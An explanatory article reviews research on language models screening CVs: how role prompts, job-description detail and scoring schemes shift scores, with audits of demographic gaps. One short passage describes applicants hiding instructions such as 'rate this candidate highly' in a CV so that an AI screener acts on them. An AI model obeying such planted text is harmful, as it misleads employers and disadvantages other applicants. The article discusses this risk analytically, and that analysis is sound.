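# Language models acting as recruiters: how the role, the job details and the scoring rules change hiring decisions

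## How a language model is set up to act as a recruiter

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many business tools. An employer can make a general-purpose model act as a recruiter by giving it a text called a recruiter prompt. The prompt assigns the model the role of hiring manager, describes a job, includes an applicant's CV and asks for a judgment, such as a score or a pass or fail. The prompt's wording may affect who gets an interview, and researchers have run a series of experiments to find out which parts matter.

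Employers using earlier screening software had to supply past applications with people's ratings, and the software learned to imitate those ratings. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that a language model can rate applicants without such examples, because it draws on general training text and needs only a description of the task. This makes the method easy to try, but the model won't reflect what a particular employer counts as a good hire unless the prompt describes it.

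### How many employers do this

There is no good figure for how many employers use language models to judge CVs. The most direct evidence comes from SHRM, the US association of human resources (HR) professionals, which surveyed its own research panel in December 2025. In SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026*, 27% of respondents said their organisation used AI in recruiting and 39% said it used AI somewhere in HR, while 54% said it had none in HR and no plans for any that year. About a third of organisations with fewer than 500 employees used AI in HR, compared with 60% of those with at least 5,000. The survey's recruiting figure also covers interview scheduling and job advertising, and includes AI other than language models, so the share of these organisations in which a language model judges CVs is presumably well below 27%. SHRM did not weight the answers to match employers at large, and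 its report gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.

Other surveys give very different results from this one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey and found that 18% of firms used AI in any business function, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly a tenth of those the Bureau approached. The survey treats human resources as one of 15 business functions (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*), so it gives no separate figure for CV screening.

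Nearly 80% of hiring managers told the CV-building company Resume Genius that they use AI in hiring, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment Process*. Only 6% of them said that AI can advance or reject people with limited human review. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports lower regular use. Of 1,725 respondents, 36.3% used AI for HR purposes at least weekly and 26.2% never did. Other figures cover software that predates ChatGPT, such as the 2021 Harvard finding, cited in *Invisible Filters* (2025), that 63% of employers had a recruitment management system.

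### The five parts of a recruiter prompt

Here is a short invented prompt for a payroll job.

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Role instruction | You are an HR hiring manager. |
| Job information | We need a payroll officer to run the monthly payroll for 300 staff, answer questions about pay and file the tax returns. |
| Criteria | Required: two years of payroll experience. Preferred: knowledge of pension rules. |
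| CV | Dana Whitlock. Payroll assistant, Harlow Foods, 2021–2025. Shop assistant, 2018–2021. Certificate in bookkeeping. |
| Answer format | Give a score from 0 to 100 and one sentence of reasons. |

The job information in this example is only a job description. It could also include employer context, meaning facts about the organisation such as its name, its culture or how selective it is.

The model receives all five parts as one text and writes a continuation. There is no personnel file behind the role instruction. "You are an HR hiring manager" steers the output towards the sort of thing hiring managers write, but it carries no information about why the last payroll officer left or whether this firm minds a gap in employment. Suppose the employer deletes the criteria. The model will still return a score, and the standard behind that score now has to come from general associations in the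 training text between payroll work and good CVs: a degree, perhaps, or an unbroken career, or a famous former employer. Those may or may not be what the firm wants. (A named employer is a partial exception, since the training text may include a good deal about a well-known organisation. The name supplies that, though; the role does not.)

Real prompts do not always contain all five parts. Gaebler and colleagues gave their models the requirements for a teaching post, the applicant's CV and a transcript of recorded interview answers, then asked for a prose summary and several ratings from 1 to 5. Their list of the prompt's components includes no role instruction. The role is therefore optional, and an experimenter can remove it to test its effect.

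The CV is the only part of the model's input that the applicant writes. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) notes that applicants can hide instructions to AI screeners in their CVs. The model receives a line such as "rate this candidate highly" in the same text as the employer's instructions, and may act on it.

### Reliability, validity and selection rate

*Can AI Judge You?* describes the task of such a screener as assessing job-relevant evidence consistently under the organisation's rules. This involves two separate requirements, reliability and validity. A screener is reliable if the same applicant gets the same result when the employer repeats the screening or changes something that should not matter, such as the order of the CVs. It is valid if the result depends only on job-relevant qualifications.

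A screener can be perfectly reliable but have no validity. For example, a screener might score four invented applicants for the payroll job only on whether they have a degree, although the job requires two years of payroll experience.

| Applicant | Payroll experience | Degree | Correct result | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abbott | 6 years | No | Advance | Reject | Reject |
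| Brandt | 3 years | No | Advance | Reject | Reject |
| Castro | None | Yes | Reject | Advance | Advance |
| Dunne | 1 year | Yes | Reject | Advance | Advance |

The two runs agree on all four candidates, and every decision is wrong. Repeating the test a thousand times would produce the same four mistakes. Runs that disagree can't both be fully correct, because if a screener advances Abbott on Monday and rejects her on Tuesday, one of those results must be an error.

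The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the screener advances. Suppose Abbott and Castro are women and Brandt and Dunne are men. The screener advances one of the two women and one of the two men, so both groups have a selection rate of 50%, and a check for equal treatment of the sexes would show no difference.

Regulators still use this kind of check because it requires only the outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio of four-fifths or less as a warning sign. The ratio depends on the cut-off score the employer chooses. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rate real applicants from 1 to 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more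 often than White applicants at a cut-off of 5. With the same ratings and a cut-off of 4, White applicants passed more often, and at 3 the groups were nearly level. These estimates were imprecise.

Validity is harder to measure because real hiring data seldom shows which decision was correct. Formal tests, such as the one in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), have to work around this.

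### Matched CVs

One part of validity, whether a screener ignores what it should, is easier to test. A researcher prepares CVs that are identical except for one feature, such as the applicant's name, and compares how the screener treats them. Social scientists call this a correspondence experiment. British researchers were using the method by 1970, but most later work follows *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004).

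Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious CVs. Most employers received four, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, the economists randomly gave one CV a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. CVs with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45%. The impact ratio was 0.67, well below four-fifths. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap. A stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American names, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

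Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that a callback is not a job offer, that some employers may not have noticed the names or read them as signs of race, and that newspaper advertisements are only one way of finding work. The experiment also needed thousands of CVs because 83% of the advertisements led to no callbacks, leaving a fairly small number of employers whose responses could show a difference.

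Language models make this method much easier to use. A human employer would notice the same CV arriving twice under different names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different CVs and rely on random assignment to balance the differences. A model keeps nothing between separate requests, so a researcher can submit the same CV under any number of names. Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed names, pronouns and other telltale details, then ran the versions through eight models. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The racial gap was in the opposite direction from the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found in Boston and Chicago.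 Other audits of language models have found gaps in the opposite direction from Gaebler and colleagues' results, and they warn against applying their findings to other tasks.

A matched-CV audit can show that changing a name changes the score, but not that the top-rated teacher is the best one, which Gaebler and colleagues checked only by informal inspection. It can also miss discrimination based on anything other than the altered feature. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the applications, a simple statistical model could still predict both quite accurately from what remained.

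### How the role entered screening systems

A language model can be told in a sentence that it is a recruiter, but for most of its history, hiring software could not use such an instruction. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) traces two decades of earlier programs that matched profiles to jobs or ranked them. *Application of LLM Agents in Recruitment* (Gan, Zhang and Mori, 2024) describes an early system built around two language models.

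First, a small model sorts the sentences of each CV by type, so that the system can remove personal information. A prompt then tells a language model to act as an HR professional at an IT company with over ten years' experience, grade the CV out of 100 and summarise it in at most 100 words. The ten CVs with the highest grades go to the final stage, where the model acts as the chief executive. It sees the ten grades and summaries, but not the CVs, and picks one person.

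Gan and colleagues tried this on 838 CVs, mostly from IT workers. In the role of chief executive, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4 both chose applicant 308, which the researchers took as a sign of human-like judgment. But that applicant also had the highest grade, 97, and one of the two replies mentioned it, so the models may have done little more than pick the highest grade. The researchers also asked for three database developers, and the model described its third choice as "primarily a firmware developer". After reviewing the CVs by hand, they still judged all three choices the most suitable.

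The best model's grades fell within five points of GPT-4's 81% of the time, but the paper treats GPT-4's grades as the right answers, so this figure measures how well one model imitates another. A fairer test used 50 CVs that three graduate students had graded with a scoring guide. GPT-4 came within five points of the students' average on half of them, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. That is decent agreement, but it is unknown whether recruiters would have agreed or whether the chosen applicants would have done the job well. The claim that the system works 11 times faster than people is based on an estimate that people would need 31 hours, which the paper calculates by dividing 442,047 words by an average reading speed. Nobody timed a recruiter, and the paper acknowledges that recruiters may not read every word.

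Later systems are more elaborate. The one in *Agentic AI for Human Resources* (Yuksel, Anees and colleagues, 2026) divides the assessment among several agents and has a model write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging each CV, for every post. The evidence for the role instruction is weaker than its popularity might suggest. Gan and colleagues wrote that role-play lets the model analyse a CV with the insight of an experienced HR expert, but they did not run the same prompt without the role, so their results cannot show whether telling the model it had ten years of experience changed any grades.

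## Does telling the model it is a recruiter change its judgment?

Several teams have compared the same prompt with and without a role, using exam questions and requests for advice. No published hiring experiment appears to do this, so most of the evidence about the recruiter role is indirect.

### Expert roles and questions with known answers

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all suggest in their user guides that people give a model a role, such as tax analyst or Python developer. The reasoning is that expert-sounding text tends to contain correct answers, so naming an expert in the prompt should produce more of them. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Wharton business school in *Playing Pretend*.

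The researchers gave six models from OpenAI and Google 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. They ran each question 25 times per prompt, because a model often answers the same hard question differently from one run to the next. One prompt added no role. Eight told the model it was a world-class expert in some field, from physics to history, and three gave it an ignorant role: a layperson, a muddled young child, and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

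On the science questions, no expert role reliably raised any model's accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, only one of the six models reliably improved: Gemini 2.0 Flash gained modestly from all five expert roles in that comparison, including 8.9 percentage points from the engineer role. Gemini 2.5 Flash's only significant improvement came on the science questions, where it scored 9.8 points higher in the role of a young child. Basil and colleagues regard both results as quirks of particular models. With dozens of comparisons, a few will also look significant by chance, and the young-child result could be one of them.

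Telling a model it was an expert in the subject being tested generally made no difference. A model told it was a physicist did no better on physics questions than one given no role. A role from the wrong field could do harm, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when given such a role, refused to answer in about 10.6 of every 25 attempts, usually saying it lacked the expertise. An employer who tells a model it is an IT recruiter and later reuses the prompt to hire nurses might want to check for such refusals.

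The ignorant roles had clearer effects. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the science questions, and the toddler role cut accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. So the models do respond to roles. They can produce worse answers on request, but the word "expert" does not seem to unlock better ones. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since every prompt, including the one with no added role, ran under a general instruction that called the model "a very intelligent assistant".)

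*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, University of Southern California, 2026) found that expert roles could make answers worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a very short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. The loss depended heavily on the model. With an expert role matched to the subject, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 68.4% to 46.3%, while Mistral-7B lost just over one point. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice when it had no role, but as a mathematician it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3 instead of one.

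Hu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that a role pushes the model towards following instructions and away from plain recall. They tested small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and the loss may shrink in larger ones.

The "alignment" in the paper's title covers style, format and the refusal of harmful requests. Roles often helped with these. A "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. The gains in style were less dependable. Mistral-7B's writing score, for example, fell from 8.05 to 7.45 out of 10 when it was given an expert role.

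### Expert roles and open-ended advice

Screening a CV is more like giving advice than taking an exam. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested roles on questions that call for advice. They wrote 1,140 questions for 38 kinds of expert, including cardiologists, economists and corporate lawyers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question four times: once with no role, once with a general expert role, and twice with a role that software picked from a library, using a different method each time. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced them.

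| Role | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Picked by text similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Picked by similarity, then by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost equal because giving the model a role raised the score for depth but lowered the score for clarity by nearly as much. Its answers contained more caveats, technical terms and structured recommendations, which caused both changes. Accuracy did not improve. The best role prompt scored slightly higher than no role on questions asking for advice (4.40 against 4.38), but no role scored highest on questions asking for an explanation.

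It is uncertain how much deeper the answers really were, because the prompts with library roles produced substantially longer answers, and a model acting as judge may give higher scores for length and professional vocabulary alone. Xiao and colleagues raise this risk. They also used only one model to generate the answers. Still, their result fits the other two studies quite well, in that a role changes how an answer sounds more reliably than it changes whether the answer is right.

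### Why screening might be different

A role instruction could change who gets an interview without changing what the model knows about the job, by shifting the standard that applicants have to meet. Unlike the answer to a physics question, whether an applicant is good enough for a payroll job depends on who is judging, unless the employer has already defined "good enough". For example, a prompt that begins "You are a hiring manager with 200 applications to clear by Friday" might well produce lower scores than "You are a career coach", because people in those two positions write differently about CVs.

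Suppose a model scores four applicants 82, 74, 68 and 51 when it is given no role, and telling it that it is a recruiter lowers every score by ten points. The ranking stays the same, so a test of whether the model can tell stronger applicants from weaker ones would show no change. But if the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, the recruiter role reduces the number of interviews from two to one.

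The safety result from Hu and colleagues is the closest parallel in the general evidence. Refusing a request, like rejecting a candidate, is a judgment with a threshold, and the role moved that threshold a long way. However, the direction to move it is obvious for a "safety monitor" but not for a "recruiter", whose job is both to turn people away and to fill vacancies.

Even if the recruiter role doesn't change the scores, it could make the written reasons sound more professional, and a manager who reads them may then trust the scores too much. This is a guess based on the advice study, which did not involve hiring.

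### What hiring experiments have varied

Castleman and colleagues came fairly close to testing the role. They asked nine models to pick the better-qualified of two candidates from their CVs, or to abstain, which was the correct answer when the two were equally qualified. They also checked whether the wording of the prompt mattered. The original prompt described the model as "an impartial hiring assistant", a version reworded by a person used "a neutral hiring assistant", and one reworded by a language model used "an objective hiring support specialist".

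| Role | Chose the better candidate, nine-model average | Abstained on equal pairs, nine-model average | Gemma 3 12B chose the better candidate | Gemma 3 12B abstained on equal pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial hiring assistant | 87% | 76% | 96% | 37% |
| Objective hiring support specialist | 86% | 69% | 87% | 33% |
| Neutral hiring assistant | 81% | 80% | 69% | 89% |

Average results were similar across the prompts, as Castleman and colleagues report, but some individual models changed considerably. (Their text says correct abstentions rose by 7 points under the "neutral" wording, but their figures for the nine models give a rise of 4.) Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, chose the better candidate 96% of the time with the original prompt and 69% with the "neutral" one. Nearly all of that drop was due to abstentions, and the model also abstained far more often on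 equal pairs, where abstaining was correct. It seems to have applied a looser standard for calling a tie, a kind of shift that a test with known answers would miss. Claude Sonnet 4 moved the other way under the "objective" wording, with correct abstentions falling from 95% to 72%.

These shifts should not be attributed to the role. "Impartial" and "neutral" mean much the same, and the researchers also reworded the rest of the instructions, including the sentence about when to abstain. More importantly, all three prompts make the model some kind of hiring assistant, so the check doesn't show what would happen if the prompt gave it no role and just presented the job description and the two CVs and asked which candidate was better qualified.

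By contrast, the prompt that Gaebler and colleagues describe for rating teachers has no role instruction, and none of their variations adds one. They had a model reword the prompt, dropped the request for a summary, and added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. GPT-3.5 still gave women and minority applicants moderately higher ratings. Comparing their results with those of Castleman and colleagues would not show the effect of the role, because the jobs, models and answer formats also differ.

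*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) provides evidence that a role can change a model's hiring decisions. For each of 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal, the study asked models whether Mr. X or Ms. X, described as equally qualified, should get the interview. Llama-3.1-8B chose the woman in 41% of the cases where it made a choice. This fell to 11% when the prompt gave the model a disagreeable personality. It rose above 95% when the prompt made the model very open to new experience, or had it speak as Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century advocate of women's rights.

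The task makes such large swings easy to produce because the candidates differ only in sex. With no difference in qualifications to settle the choice, a slight push in either direction can change thousands of decisions. Real CVs would give the model more information to base its choice on. The disagreeable personality also made the model refuse to choose much more often, so its 11% figure covers fewer advertisements. The prompts varied the recruiter's character or whose perspective the model took, so they do not isolate the effect of the plain sentence "You are a recruiter", which carries far less information than a personality does.

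Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, cast six small models as a professional recruiter in some runs and as a job seeker in others. They found that the wording of job advertisements affected the two roles differently. But the models rated how strongly to recommend the job to a candidate when cast as a recruiter, and their own interest in applying when cast as a job seeker. Either the role or the question could therefore have caused the difference.

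### Crediting the role with effects it may not have

Like the tests of Gan and colleagues' system, *You Are Rejected!* (2025) kept the role in place throughout. It gave nine models candidates' completed questionnaires and an HR prompt intended to "activate HR mode". None of the models rated any candidate "Not Recommended", and two gave everyone the top rating. Because every model received the same prompt, the study can't show whether the HR role made them lenient or whether they would have been just as generous without it.

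*AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) gives the model a much grander role, as a leading expert on graduate recruitment in Japan with 25 years' experience and more than 2,000 CVs reviewed. Adding three sample CVs raised a small model's agreement with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, from 60.6% to 67.5%. The paper reports no run without the role, so this improvement is evidence that the examples help but can't be credited to the role. Three OpenAI models used the same role and criteria to produce the reference verdicts and failed to agree on 39% of the CVs, so the role did not give them a common standard and may have little effect.

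The same problem affects findings of bias. Suppose a researcher tells a model that it is a recruiter, submits matched CVs under two names, and finds that one name scores six points higher. The invented figures below show three possible results of the same test without the recruiter role.

| Prompt | Name A | Name B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the role (the only version run) | 70 | 64 | 6 |
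| Without it, if the role only makes scoring stricter | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| Without it, if the role creates the gap | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Without it, if the role halves the gap | 70 | 58 | 12 |

The researcher has only the top row, which is consistent with all the others. It shows that the model treats the two names differently under this prompt, but it gives no reason to think that "acting as a recruiter" makes the model biased or that deleting the role would help.

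The missing comparison would be easy to run, but researchers would need to be careful about what they delete, because role instructions often contain criteria. The prompt in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tells the model to act as an experienced and fair recruiter and to judge candidates "solely on the basis of their skills and professional experience". The AutoScreen-FW role lists faults to look for, such as excessive humility and getting the company's name wrong. Castleman and colleagues' system prompt also includes a warning against favouring the CV that comes first. Researchers should delete only the words that assign the role, because removing any of these passages whole could change the results through the loss of the criteria or the warning.

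A fair test would also control for prompt length by including a version that replaces the role with a neutral sentence of similar length. Hu and colleagues found that models trained for step-by-step reasoning gained about as much from an irrelevant role as from a matching one, apparently because any extra context helped. The test would also run each version with and without hiring criteria, since a role can influence the standard most when the employer has not written one down.

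## Scoring the same CVs with a full and a shortened job description

When an employer gives a model only a few lines about a job, the model has to fill in the rest of the hiring criteria. *Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025) tested how this affects the scores. Claude, GPT and Gemini were each given CVs for an associate product manager, a junior post that involves planning what a software product should do. The prompt told each model to assume it was "the Talent Acquisition Head of a company", score ten CVs out of 100, and then explain how it had divided the 100 points. The prompt contained no scoring scheme, so each model made up its own. Three recruiters with six to ten years' experience received much the same task by email.

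### Four versions of one job

The full job description gave the pay, the location (Gurgaon, India) and detailed duties such as gathering user requirements, managing a backlog of planned features and doing market research. In two further conditions, the researchers added a profile of the employer, either a multinational software company with a clear hierarchy or a small start-up with fluid roles. The last condition used a shortened description with no employer profile. It kept the job title, a basic description of the role and the core requirements, but left out the detailed duties, the location and the pay.

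Each model scored ten different CVs under all four conditions. It also scored ten copies of a single CV under every condition except the shortened one.

| CVs | Job information | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten different | Full description | 66.6 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Ten different | Full, plus multinational | 67.5 | 58.5 | 73.5 |
| Ten different | Full, plus start-up | 61.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
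| Ten different | Shortened description | 65.6 | 82.9 | 72.0 |
| Ten copies of one | Full description | 69.4 | 50.5 | 72.8 |
| Ten copies of one | Full, plus multinational | 66.5 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Ten copies of one | Full, plus start-up | 73.3 | 77.8 | 73.6 |

With ten different CVs and the full description, the three models' average scores were within 2.3 points of one another. Shortening the description raised GPT's average by 18.6 points and Gemini's by 6.6, and lowered Claude's by 1.0. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 70, an applicant with GPT's average score would have been rejected with the full description and would have passed comfortably with the short one.

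GPT's scores may rise with the shortened description because the model takes points off for everything in the description that the CV doesn't show. The ranking prompt in *ConFit v3* (2026), a system for matching CVs to jobs, explicitly tells the model to rate a match as worse the more stated mandatory criteria a candidate fails to meet. Suppose the full description lists seven duties and a CV shows experience of four. Deleting the duties would remove three gaps and raise the score. The higher score would be reasonable for the shortened description, but misleading for an employer who still cares about the missing duties. Varshney and Ganuthula instead call the rise "score inflation" and suggest that the model responds to missing information with optimism. That assumes the lower score was right, and nobody knows the right score for these applicants.

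This explanation is untested, and Claude's steady average suggests that it does not apply to every model. A small trial in *Humanless Resources?*, by the campaign group Privacy International, also seems to count against it. When the group added a language requirement to a legal job in Manatal, a commercial recruiting tool, an applicant's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no languages. But the requirement accepted any of six languages, including English, so a CV written in English arguably met it.

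The recruiters' scores changed less. With the shortened description they averaged 43.0, 68.5 and 45.0, close to their averages across the conditions with different CVs (47.5, 65.8 and 41.3). Varshney and Ganuthula conclude that human expertise protects against missing information. However, the recruiters' instructions covered all four tasks, so they had probably read the full description before the short one and could fill in the missing duties from memory, which a model starting a new chat could not do.

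### How far to trust the numbers

The study contains 420 scores, which is six evaluators times seven conditions times ten CVs. Each model therefore answered once per condition, scoring all ten CVs in a single chat. Anything that raised or lowered the scores in that chat would have affected all ten together, but the statistical tests treat them as ten independent observations.

The paper doesn't test the effect of shortening statistically, but a rough check is possible using the largest standard deviation it reports for a model's scores, 15.5 points. With that much spread, the averages of two independent sets of ten scores would differ by at least 18.6 points, as GPT's did, less than 2% of the time by chance. GPT's rise looks real on this test, but the scores weren't independent, and the study has only one GPT reply for each version of the description. Gemini's rise of 6.6 points could easily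 be chance.

Scores for the same CV can vary a great deal from one reply to the next. Pinggy's *HackerRank Open-Sourced Its ATS* (2026), a software company's blog post, describes how a programmer ran one CV through HackerRank's free scoring tool 100 times and got scores from 66 to 99. The tool uses a small model by default and chains several requests together, so GPT's scores may vary less. Still, when Privacy International submitted the same CV for ten identical legal jobs on Talenteria, another commercial platform, the scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10.

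Scoring CVs in batches is realistic. For example, a school district's prompt in Education Week's *From prompts to personnel* (2026) has a model compare batches of CVs and give each candidate a compatibility score. But an experiment that scores CVs this way needs many batches.

Some of the printed statistics are also wrong. To compare the three models, Varshney and Ganuthula used an F statistic, which divides the variation between the models' averages by the variation among each model's own scores. With three models and 30 scores, the probability of getting a value of at least F by chance is p = (1 + 2F/27)^(−13.5). For the start-up condition with different CVs, the paper gives F = 3.83, which makes p about 0.034. Varshney and Ganuthula print 0.344 and conclude that the models did not differ, but the correct value is below their significance threshold of 0.1. Another p-value, printed as 0.004,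 should be 0.0004, which doesn't change the conclusion. The abstract counts significant differences in four of eight conditions, but the paper reports only seven conditions, and five of them show significant differences after the correction.

The paper does not discuss a more worrying result, which follows from the same F values and the averages. Within one condition, the standard deviation of a model's ten scores was typically about 10 to 12 points, both for ten copies of the same CV and for ten different applicants. Unless the applicants were almost equally good, their scores should have varied more than the scores for identical CVs. Putting the copies in one chat and asking for ten scores may have encouraged the models to score them differently, and the estimate depends on the published F values being accurate. But if the estimate is right, an individual score in this study means very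 little with either job description.

GPT's response to the multinational is hard to interpret for similar reasons. With ten copies of one CV, adding the company's profile raised GPT's average from 50.5 to 76.1. With ten different CVs, the same profile lowered it from 64.3 to 58.5. Varshney and Ganuthula count both as evidence that GPT adapts strongly to the employer. Perhaps the copied CV suited a multinational unusually well and the other applicants did not. The 50.5, the lowest model average in the study, may also have come from one unusually harsh reply, which would exaggerate the rise.

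The comparison with the recruiters is weaker still. One of them gave every candidate zero in some later conditions, possibly because of fatigue. According to the paper, the recruiters' averages were consistently below the models', but two recruiters averaged 60.0 and 62.5 on the copied CV with the full description, well above GPT's 50.5. The significance tests compare all six evaluators at once, so a disagreement between two recruiters could produce a significant result. The paper also gives the same three p-values for the copied CV and for the different CVs despite different F values, which is impossible with the same number of scores. A much larger study, *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* by Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, gives better evidence that models and people disagree. It found only a weak correlation between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings of 736 real CVs.

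Varshney and Ganuthula also don't name the model versions, so nobody can repeat the runs exactly. Their result suggests that shortening the job description can change scores a lot in some models, but it would take many fresh chats to establish how much scores change and which models are prone to it.

### The weights the models reported

The prompt asked each model to explain its scoring, so the study also recorded the weights stated in those explanations. GPT's stated weights changed when the prompt described the multinational.

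| Category | Full description | Full, plus multinational |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant work experience | 30% | 25% |
| Education | 20% | 20% |
| Internships | 20% | 15% |
| Skills and certificates | 15% | 15% |
| Achievements, leadership and responsibility | 15% | 15% |
| Soft skills and extracurricular activities | none | 10% |

Varshney and Ganuthula take this as a sign that GPT recognised what a large company needs. But only 10 of the 100 points moved between categories, so if GPT had marked each category the same way both times, no CV's total could have changed by more than 10 points. The copied CV's average rose by 25.6. If these weights belong to those runs, most of the rise must have come from more generous marks within the categories.

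Claude's stated weights were steadier: 30–35% for technical skills and experience, 20% for education, and the rest for product thinking, soft skills and cultural fit. Cultural fit received 10–15%, apparently even when the prompt didn't describe the company. The paper gives no weights for Gemini, and none for GPT with the shortened description, where they would have been most useful.

A more basic reason to doubt such reports is that the prompt asked for the scores first and the scheme second. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so unless it worked out a scheme beforehand, it came up with its explanation of the scores only after writing them.

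Models can sometimes report accurately how much weight they give each factor in a decision. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) found that training models on examples of accurate reports made them better at describing the weights behind their other choices, including weights that the training had not changed. The trained models did about as well as people in the most favourable human study, where reported and actual weights correlated at about 0.80. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models trained to make decisions for fictitious characters could report their weights accurately without any training in reporting, although some models' reports remained unfaithful. Nobody checked the reports in the CV study against the scores. An employer who wants to know a model's real weights would do better to infer them from its decisions, as *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026)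 does.

### One CV, two jobs

The shortened description still named the job. Without a job, a score for "fit" has no meaning, because fit means how well a person suits a job. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) defines the score as a function of both the CV and the job, and points out that the same CV should score differently for an HR intern role and an HR director role.

Dana Whitlock, the invented applicant from the payroll example, has four years' experience as a payroll assistant and three as a shop assistant. She might score 85 for a payroll job that requires two years of payroll experience, and 30 for a job managing a shop that requires three years in charge of staff. If the prompt doesn't mention a job, no score is correct. A model will usually produce one anyway, perhaps by guessing the job from the CV. Dana's latest post was in payroll, so the model may well guess payroll and give her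 a high score. Guessing this way would raise most applicants' scores, since people tend to look qualified for the work they already do.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a similar situation. They gave seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 120 real CVs and a prompt that named only the job title. When the data had no title for a CV, they used the applicant's most recent job, which gave that applicant an advantage. The models had to rate each applicant from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire them, and name a salary.

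A job title does not specify how good an applicant has to be, and the hiring decisions shifted easily. Asking the models to give a reason made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire, depending on the rest of the prompt and on how it indicated gender. The models also had to choose a salary without being given a pay range. Most of them offered women slightly less than men with identical CVs, even though they generally rated women as more qualified and hired them more often. A full description with a pay range might have reduced both effects, but the study did not test one.

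Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring the quality of the writing instead, such as whether an answer starts with its conclusion or contains typing errors. Their graduate-recruitment system receives the applicant's answers and the position applied for, but no job description. Writing quality can be judged without knowing the job, but the models still disagreed about it. Without sample CVs, one small model agreed with GPT-5.1 on 85.5% of CVs but with GPT-5.2 on only 60.6%.

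HackerRank's tool scores software developers without a job description. According to Pinggy, open-source work and personal projects make up 65% of the score. This weighting may not suit the job the employer is filling. An engineer with fifteen years of work on a bank's private systems would have little to show in either category, yet might be the right person for a job at another bank.

A model's general idea of a good worker can also conflict with what a particular employer wants. In *You Are Rejected!*, the company's preferred answer to "I am ready to make important decisions at any time" was only 3 out of 9. Nine models acting as HR managers assessed a candidate who gave all the preferred answers, and seven recommended the candidate only with reservations. The paper attributes this to the models' generic picture of an "ideal worker".

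A model may not use the job description it is given. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms with CVs that did not match the role. Several platforms that had looked relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. An employer can run a simple version of this check by submitting one CV for two very different jobs. If the scores are the same, the job description is not affecting them.

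### Asking for the missing details

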